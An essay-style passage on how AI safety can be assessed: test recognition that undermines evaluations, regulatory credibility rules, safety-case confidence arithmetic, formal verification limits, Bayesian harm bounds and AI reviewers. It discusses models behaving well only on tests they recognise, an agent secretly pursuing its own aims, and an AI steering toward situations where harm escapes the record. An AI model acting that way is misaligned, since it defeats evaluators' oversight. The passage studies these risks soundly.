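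Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks and in 1 percent of tests it mistakes for real tasks, but never in a test it recognises. An evaluator runs 3,000 tests without a failure, which would normally support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. If the model recognised 90 percent of the tests, only 300 could have revealed a failure, and there is about a 5 percent chance that all 300 would pass. The evaluator can then defend a bound of only 1 in 100. If the model recognised every test, she can defend no bound. To choose among these figures, she needs to know how often the model recognised tests, including when it gave no sign of doing so.

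These signs undermine the assumption of exchangeability, since the tests and the real tasks differ in a way that the model can detect. They are not evidence of hidden misconduct, because a model that recognises tests may still behave just as well in use. Making tests more realistic should help. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. This brings the tests closer to one kind of use, but customers may use a model in ways that OpenAI's staff never do.

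### Methods chosen by regulators

Regulators have to approve or reject products while philosophers are still debating these questions. They can set the method by rule, specifying in advance which kinds of evidence count.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took this approach in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI models that companies use to support decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The draft uses *credibility* in much the same sense as the V&V 40 standard for medical devices. To establish credibility, a company defines the question and the model's role in answering it, assesses the risk, plans and runs tests, documents the results and judges whether the model is adequate. The risk depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

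Suppose a drug occasionally causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which patients can go home after a dose. The FDA would treat this as high-risk and expect strong evidence. If the evidence fell short, the company could test further, have doctors decide using other information as well, or stop using the model. The FDA's draft guidance sets no general failure rate and does not legally bind companies, which may propose another approach. The company and the FDA's reviewers must still judge whether the patients in the test data resemble future patients.

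The European Union's AI Act goes further in giving a method official status. Levy and Perl note that its Articles 9 and 15 require risk management, accuracy and robustness for high-risk systems, but specify no numerical threshold or form of evidence. *Harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are supposed to supply the details. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the standards were late, until at the latest December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

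A legal presumption determines who has to prove what and gives developers a target, but it does not make the prescribed tests better at predicting failures. Article 82 of the Act allows national authorities to act against a system that complies with the rules but still presents a risk. This provision would be pointless if "safe" meant only "passed by the official method". The authorities would have to use some other method to detect the risk, as a defender of the radical view could point out, but that method could show that the official one had given the wrong answer.

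### Ninety-five percent confidence in seven parts

Developers can also gather their evidence into a safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* why traditional safety cases fit AI poorly. Aircraft engineers specify what a control system should do and then show that it does so, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. Developers often have no agreed right answers to check a model's outputs against, so they argue that it is no worse than the people or software it replaces. A supplier may also change a model without telling the companies that build products on it, which leaves their safety cases out of date.

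Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put a number on such a case. Their example was an *inability argument*, which claims that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do the harm in question, here to help people carry out cyberattacks. They took a fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold, and asked how confident an assessor must be in each to have 95 percent confidence in the conclusion. The answer was 99.3 percent by either of two methods. Multiplying the confidences gives

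0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952

and adding up the doubts gives 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 percent, which leaves 95.1.

A complete safety case has many more parts. If it had 70, with 99.3 percent confidence in each, multiplying them would give only 61 percent confidence in the conclusion. Reaching 95 percent would require about 99.93 percent confidence in each part. Barrett and colleagues think that even 99.3 percent would be very hard to justify for claims about the future, such as how attackers will use a model. They also consider 95 percent only modestly high, and a regulator would want far more if the possible harm were catastrophic.

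They stress that the result depends on the structure of the argument. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion would raise the assessor's confidence. A developer could also have more confidence in a weaker claim, for instance that the chance of damage above a stated sum is below a stated figure. The number of parts in the argument depends partly on how it is presented, as does the number of defeaters engineers count.

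Someone has to supply the confidences. Barrett and colleagues tried a *Delphi* procedure, in which experts give estimates, consider one another's reasons and revise, but they used language models as the experts. Other people can rerun the procedure and read all the reasoning, which is an advantage over asking a committee. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, as Roxanne's ten identical checks of her fuel gauge showed. Scorzato similarly points out that if a second network is used to flag the first's doubtful predictions, the user has to trust both networks. Barrett and colleagues value the exercise mainly because it makes people look for weaknesses, and they recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws.

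### Auditing the research instead of the system

If nobody can defend a number for the system, an authority can still check how people arrived at their claims about it. Navaie (2026) proposes a code of conduct for this in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Its eight principles would require researchers, among other things, to register their hypotheses in advance, report failed experiments, keep a list of what they do not know, and commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. Reviewers would score a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle. Researchers could withhold dangerous or confidential details if they said what they had left out and why. The code is meant only to produce a research record that outsiders can inspect and contest, not to certify any AI system as safe.

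Navaie's reason is that the possible inputs to a general-purpose AI system are practically endless, so no finite set of tests can establish that it is safe in general. Levy and Perl borrow a target of one failure in a billion hours from aviation, but Navaie rejects it for *alignment*, the problem of keeping an AI system's aims compatible with human values. Such a target makes sense only with accident statistics, well-defined ways of failing and a system that stays the same, and alignment researchers have none of these. A braking system has a much narrower task than a general-purpose AI system, so the two proposals conflict less than they seem to. But the calculation with Hoeffding's inequality suggests that the target is out of reach even for a braking system.

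In a pilot study, Navaie looked for good practice in ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an external audit or an outside attempt to break its main result. With only ten papers, the true proportion that cite any of these could be as high as 28 percent, and Navaie coded the papers alone. In a separate audit of eight papers, raters agreed well, at 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This shows that people can apply the scores consistently. Testing whether papers with high scores make more accurate claims about safety would require a record of claims that later proved right or wrong.

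An auditor applying the code still needs a method, because she must judge what counts as good evidence, but she needs much less than she would to certify the system. She can establish, without any theory of how the network works, that an evaluator never estimated how often a model recognised that it was being tested, or that nobody outside the company repeated the tests. Either discovery is a reason to trust the safety claim less. If she finds no fault, she still cannot say how often the model will fail, because even carefully documented tests may differ from the tasks that people give it next year.

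## Whether proofs or weighted hypotheses remove the dependence

Tests always leave out some future inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover them all. In *formal verification*, someone specifies in a logical language what a program must do and proves that it does this for every permitted input. Another program, the *proof checker*, confirms each step. If such a proof could show that a system is safe, a certifier would not need to run a sample of tests or judge which past cases resemble future ones.

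### A theorem and a physical machine

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that verifying programs is impossible in principle. A proof concerns an abstract program, but the program that runs is stored in a physical computer's memory, and no proof about the abstract program guarantees how the computer will behave. He thought that people who claimed otherwise were making a category error by confusing what we can know by reasoning alone with what we can know only by observation.

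In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson replies that physicists also prove theorems, such as *E* = *mc*², about idealised models and use them to predict what real things will do. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that a proof makes testing unnecessary. Paulson concedes that proofs do not escape Hume's problem, since a model that is accurate today could fail tomorrow.

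Fetzer was right that no proof can guarantee how hardware will behave, but this is a poor reason to give up proofs. A proof's conclusion, like the result of the calculation for the steel joint, is only as good as its premises.

Proofs are also more useful for software than for bridges, because testers can infer so little about how software will behave in conditions they haven't tried. Paulson notes that an experienced motorist can drive a car briefly and predict how it will cope with a steep hill. A computer system is more like a car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Engineers still test verified software. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that the things to test in seL4, a verified operating system kernel, include code that the proofs assume is correct, configurations they do not cover, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface does what people intended.

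### What the proofs of 123 libraries cover

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on vast numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Anthropic turned the expected results of these tests into statements to prove.

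According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs that call the libraries. Each proof shows that the program will exit normally for any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. By comparison, 100 million fuzzing runs without a crash support a failure rate of at most 3 in 100 million. That bound holds only if future inputs resemble the fuzzer's, and attackers look for inputs that differ from them.

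Anthropic said that the work took a few weeks, as EconoTimes reports. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library. The result still depends on several assumptions:

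| Part of the system | Its place in the argument |
|---|---|
| What the compiled program does with each input under 64 MB | Proved |
| The compiler | Not needed, because the proofs concern its output |
| The statement of what the program must do | Chosen by people, who have to judge whether it is the right one |
| The core of Rocq, the proof checker | Assumed to accept only valid proofs |
| The models of the RISC-V processor and of Linux | Assumed to match real chips and the real operating system |
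| Multithreading, dynamic linking and faulty hardware | Outside the proofs |

Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that working with compiled code removes a large assumption, since compilers have many bugs. But the models of the processor and Linux remain, and both need checking. He would like people to specify which properties they have verified instead of calling software "verified". The 123 libraries illustrate his point, because a library that only read its input and exited normally could also satisfy the property.

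### Proving the wrong thing

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often a proof establishes little about the task. They had Claude Opus 4.7 solve 164 short programming problems ten times each, using an earlier team's method. The proof checker accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. Of those, only 1.9 percent had a proof that referred to a separate definition of the task, and 94.7 percent contained no statement of what the result should be. The checker had confirmed only more basic properties, such as that the program would finish.

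These figures do not show that the programs were wrong, and Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report results rather than the earlier team's method. A proof can also rely on a definition that is too weak. In their example, a program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but the definition requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore passes.

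Vempaty and colleagues then tried their own system, which accepts only proofs tied to a definition. On two sets of problems, 11 and 15 percent of its verified programs still failed tests that the system had not been given, a discrepancy that the proofs had not revealed. A weak definition is a likely cause, but a faulty test or an error in translating the program could also be responsible.

### Trusting the checker and the machine

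In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) gives the best reason for letting AI write proofs. It doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and the model will have to try again. Nobody needs to know how the model found the proof or how often the model is wrong, so this is a rare case in which someone can rely on an AI system's output without assessing the system.

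Machine-checked proofs leave people much less to inspect. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the messaging protocol Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of definitions and processor model. A reviewer who trusts the proof checker can read only those 26,000 lines, but a mistake in them could undermine everything built on them.

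*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post by kirancodes, describes an error in software that a proof had assumed to be correct. Ten AI agents had written a file-compression program and a proof that, for any file under a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed version returns the original. A Claude agent then ran about 106 million fuzzing tests on the program. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the *runtime*, the supporting software that all programs written in the proof language Lean use when they run.

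The runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes of memory to store *n* bytes of data. For ordinary whole numbers this is always enough. A 64-bit computer, however, starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴, so if a malicious file sets *n* to 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23

and the program can write far more data than fits into those 23 bytes. The agent also crashed the program with a 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes, because nobody had verified the part that reads file headers. Both faults lay outside what the proofs covered. The verified code came out of the test extremely well, but the test also supports Fetzer's warning, since the theorem was true and the running program was still unsafe.

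The models of machines and languages also need evidence, which people get largely by testing. In the same project as the library proofs, Anthropic had Claude write an interpreter for part of Python and prove that it matched a formal description of how Python behaves. OpenNET reports that the interpreter and the standard one, CPython, gave the same results on 99.95 percent of 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The other 850 or so were known special cases. This is good evidence for the formal description, but it is a track record, so relying on it requires assumptions about future cases.

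The processor model describes a physical processor, whose transistors switch as the model requires because of the physics of silicon. People accepted that physics by the same kind of selection method they used for Hooke's law. An engineer who believes that silicon's behavior will change at the end of next year can accept all 180 million lines and still expect the libraries to crash that January.

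### A model of the world

A proof that a braking system never hits a pedestrian would need premises about roads and people as well as silicon. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework for such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, for instance how quickly a car stops on a wet road
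- a *safety specification*, which says which states of the world are unacceptable
- a *verifier*, which checks whether an action or a general policy would violate the specification

The verifier can be as rigorous as the proof checker for the libraries. The world model has the same role as the accepted laws in the steel joint calculation, but it must cover much more. Nobody has a single model of pedestrians as trustworthy as a model of a processor, so Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to be a set of hypotheses, each with a probability.

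Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, examine how a verifier could use such a set. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the available data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the member who is right may be outvoted. If it instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, that figure is at least as high as the true probability, whoever is right.

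Some theories deserve more weight than others, so Bengio and colleagues update a prior by Bayes's theorem. Write *w*(τ) for the weight of theory τ after the data and *h*(τ) for the probability of harm that τ gives to an action. Their rule picks the *cautious* theory τ′, for which *w*(τ) × *h*(τ) is largest, and uses *h*(τ′) as the bound. They prove that if the data are independent draws from one distribution, and the true theory τ* started with a weight above zero, then after enough data

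*h*(τ*) ≤ *h*(τ′)

Because τ′ has the largest product of weight and harm probability, *w*(τ*) × *h*(τ*) cannot exceed *w*(τ′) × *h*(τ′). With enough data, the true theory τ* has at least as much weight as any other. Its harm probability then cannot be higher than that of τ′, or its product would be larger.

### Three hypotheses about one action

Suppose a verifier has three hypotheses about what will happen if an AI system takes a certain action:

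| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the last column, about 0.005. The cautious rule selects hypothesis C and gives 0.5, about a hundred times as much. If the limit is 0.01, a verifier that uses the average allows the action, and one that uses the cautious rule blocks it.

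The average is the right figure for someone who believes the weights and wants to minimise expected harm. Nearly all of its value comes from the least likely hypothesis, as in the formula for flawed arguments. The cautious figure is an upper limit on the chance of harm, not an estimate of it, and it holds whichever of the three hypotheses is true. Its drawback is that it blocks an action that, by the verifier's own weights, is 99 percent likely to have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm.

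The rule can also report a bound that is too low. If the weights are instead 0.90, 0.0999 and 0.0001, the products are 0.00009, 0.0000999 and 0.00005, so the rule picks B and reports 0.001. If C is true, the real probability of harm is 500 times higher. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees a valid bound only after enough data, but Bengio and colleagues do not calculate how much is enough. An observation slightly more than twice as probable under C as under A or B would make the rule pick C, but until then the verifier has no sign that its bound is too low.

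### What the theorem assumes about the hypotheses

Listing many hypotheses is an advance over choosing one law, because the engineer no longer has to know which is true, as long as the true one is on the list. But Podobnik and Živko argued that nobody can list all the alternatives to a general law, and the theorem for independent data covers only lists that one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true hypothesis is missing, the weight moves to the hypotheses that come closest to it in predicting the observations. A hypothesis can come very close on the observations and still be badly wrong about harm, for example if the data contain no accidents.

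The theorem also requires that no two theories on the list give the same probabilities to the observations. The ordinary law of steel and its rival give the same probabilities to all observations made before midnight at the end of next year. The theorem thus assumes that the data can eventually distinguish the theories, whereas underdetermination is the claim that they cannot.

Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for data that are not independent. These bounds hold only with a certain probability, and raising that probability generally makes them looser. Because the true theory generated the data, the data seldom count heavily against it. If its weight started at *w*, the chance that it will ever fall to δ*w* is at most δ. An assessor could therefore use the highest harm probability among all theories with a weight still above δ*w* as an upper bound, which would fail with a probability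 of at most δ.

Suppose the engineer gives the rival law of steel a starting weight of 1 in 10,000 and chooses δ = 0.05. Any theory with a weight above 5 in a million stays in consideration. No test before midnight reduces the rival's weight, so her cautious figure for the joints in January is 0.24. If she gives the same starting weight to the theory that all steel will shatter at midnight, the figure is 1, and she must close every steel bridge. She can avoid this by giving such theories a weight of zero, or a weight below her cut-off, but then the guarantee no longer applies if one of them is true.

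Her choice of starting weights is therefore a selection method expressed in numbers. The numbers help in one respect, because a critic can inspect them and recalculate the bound with others, but she cannot use the bound to justify the weights.

The verifier also has to learn what counts as harm. Its developers need not define harm completely, but they must supply data that carry information about it, and Bengio and colleagues leave the design of that process to future work. They also note that if a record of harm is accurate except in some hard-to-reach situations, an AI system might try to bring about one of those situations, causing harm that the record does not show. A verifier that learned from the record would then approve the action.

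In practice, nobody can calculate the weights exactly for a rich set of theories. Bengio and colleagues expect machine learning to estimate them, and list errors in those estimates among the open problems. The guarantee for one AI system would then depend on how well another estimates probabilities.

### Letting AI write the safety case

AI systems could do more of the work of choosing and judging hypotheses. A model that has read most of science could suggest theories an engineer has overlooked, and a longer list is more likely to contain the true one. If such a model had suggested to Kelvin that the Earth has an unknown source of heat, he would at least have had to consider it. But somebody still has to weigh the suggestions. A model trained on human science has probably learned the human preference for laws without dates in them, so if it rejects the rival law of steel, its agreement with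 the engineer is weak evidence that she is right.

AI can also write the safety case, or review one that somebody else wrote. Graydon and Lehman examined proposals of both kinds for NASA in a March 2025 report, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. One of their criticisms was that such proposals lack a rationale for using language models. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, tries to answer part of this criticism by setting out what automation is supposed to achieve, such as fewer errors and faster production. He had helped to build a tool that assembles safety cases from formal theories, and he lists five ways in which automation could disappoint:

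- A language model may produce a plausible argument with mistakes that reviewers find hard to spot.
- A field may have no reusable theories for the tool to work from, so that it saves no effort.
- Checking a theory may require as much understanding as reading the whole case.
- Reviewers who receive a finished case may discuss and challenge it less than people who work through the argument themselves.
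- The argument may be consistent and yet lose touch with how people operate the system.

The list comes from a brainstorming exercise, so it suggests what to look for but not how often it happens. Bloomfield's main concern is with the purpose of a safety case, which is to show that people understand the risks they are accepting. When engineers wrote a good case by hand, the document was evidence that they understood the system, but a machine-written case provides no such evidence. Its readers may also overestimate how well they understand it until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

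Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, turn this concern into a procedure. The person who decides whether to deploy a system must show that she understands the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision, and how people have framed it. For each, she must be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. She must also record what she does not understand and whether it matters.

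Barrett and colleagues tried the procedure on two cases. In the first, a fictional robot maker wants an AI agent to write code for machines that work alongside people, and the danger is that the agent secretly pursues its own aims. The second was the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that they could apply the procedure and that it led them to improve the safety argument, the system and the decision. They also devised tests of a decision maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether people who pass make better decisions.

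Such tests could identify a manager who signs a case she cannot follow, but they are less useful against a mistake that everyone shares. Boeing's engineers, for example, could have explained in detail how tear straps would make a torn panel flap open, and would probably have done well on most of the five abilities. The procedure is most likely to catch such a mistake by requiring people to challenge the argument and by checking for simplifications that may not be true enough for the decision.

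### When a second AI is an independent check

A reviewer is useful only if it catches mistakes that the writer missed. Suppose an AI system writes safety arguments, and 100 of them contain a serious mistake. If a second system catches 90 percent of the mistakes, 10 get through. But suppose half of the mistakes come from a misconception that both systems learned in training, and the reviewer misses all of these. If it catches 90 percent of the others, 55 mistakes get through, 50 of them from the shared misconception. A third system with the same misconception might catch nearly all of the other 5, but adding more such reviewers won't reduce the 50.

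The programs that Knight and Leveson compared shared more errors than chance would produce, even though different people wrote them. Two copies of one language model have far more in common. Different models may also have a lot in common, since developers train them on much of the same text.

It is hard to measure how much two systems share. An evaluator could plant mistakes in safety arguments and count how many the reviewer finds, but she can plant only mistakes she has thought of. The ones that matter most here are those that neither she nor the models would recognise as mistakes. To estimate how many of these there are, she would need a large set of real arguments whose outcomes later became known, and human experts lack such a set too. If she asked the reviewer how reliable it is, she would be bootstrapping, as Roxanne does with the fuel gauge.

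She has better options if part of the check does not depend on a model's judgement. A proof checker applies the same fixed rules whoever wrote the proof, so a sound one rejects any invalid proof, though it can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Running the system is another check. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents copied functions of the standard Python interpreter into Lean. A copy counted only if a second agent had reviewed it and it matched real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. The comparison can expose an error even if both agents misread the same line of code, provided that one of those inputs triggers it.

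People can also make a reviewer more independent by limiting what it knows. Before kirancodes had Claude attack the compression program, he removed the theorems and documentation because he suspected that an agent told the code was correct might give up too early. Claude found the fault in a part of the system whose correctness was assumed in every Lean proof.
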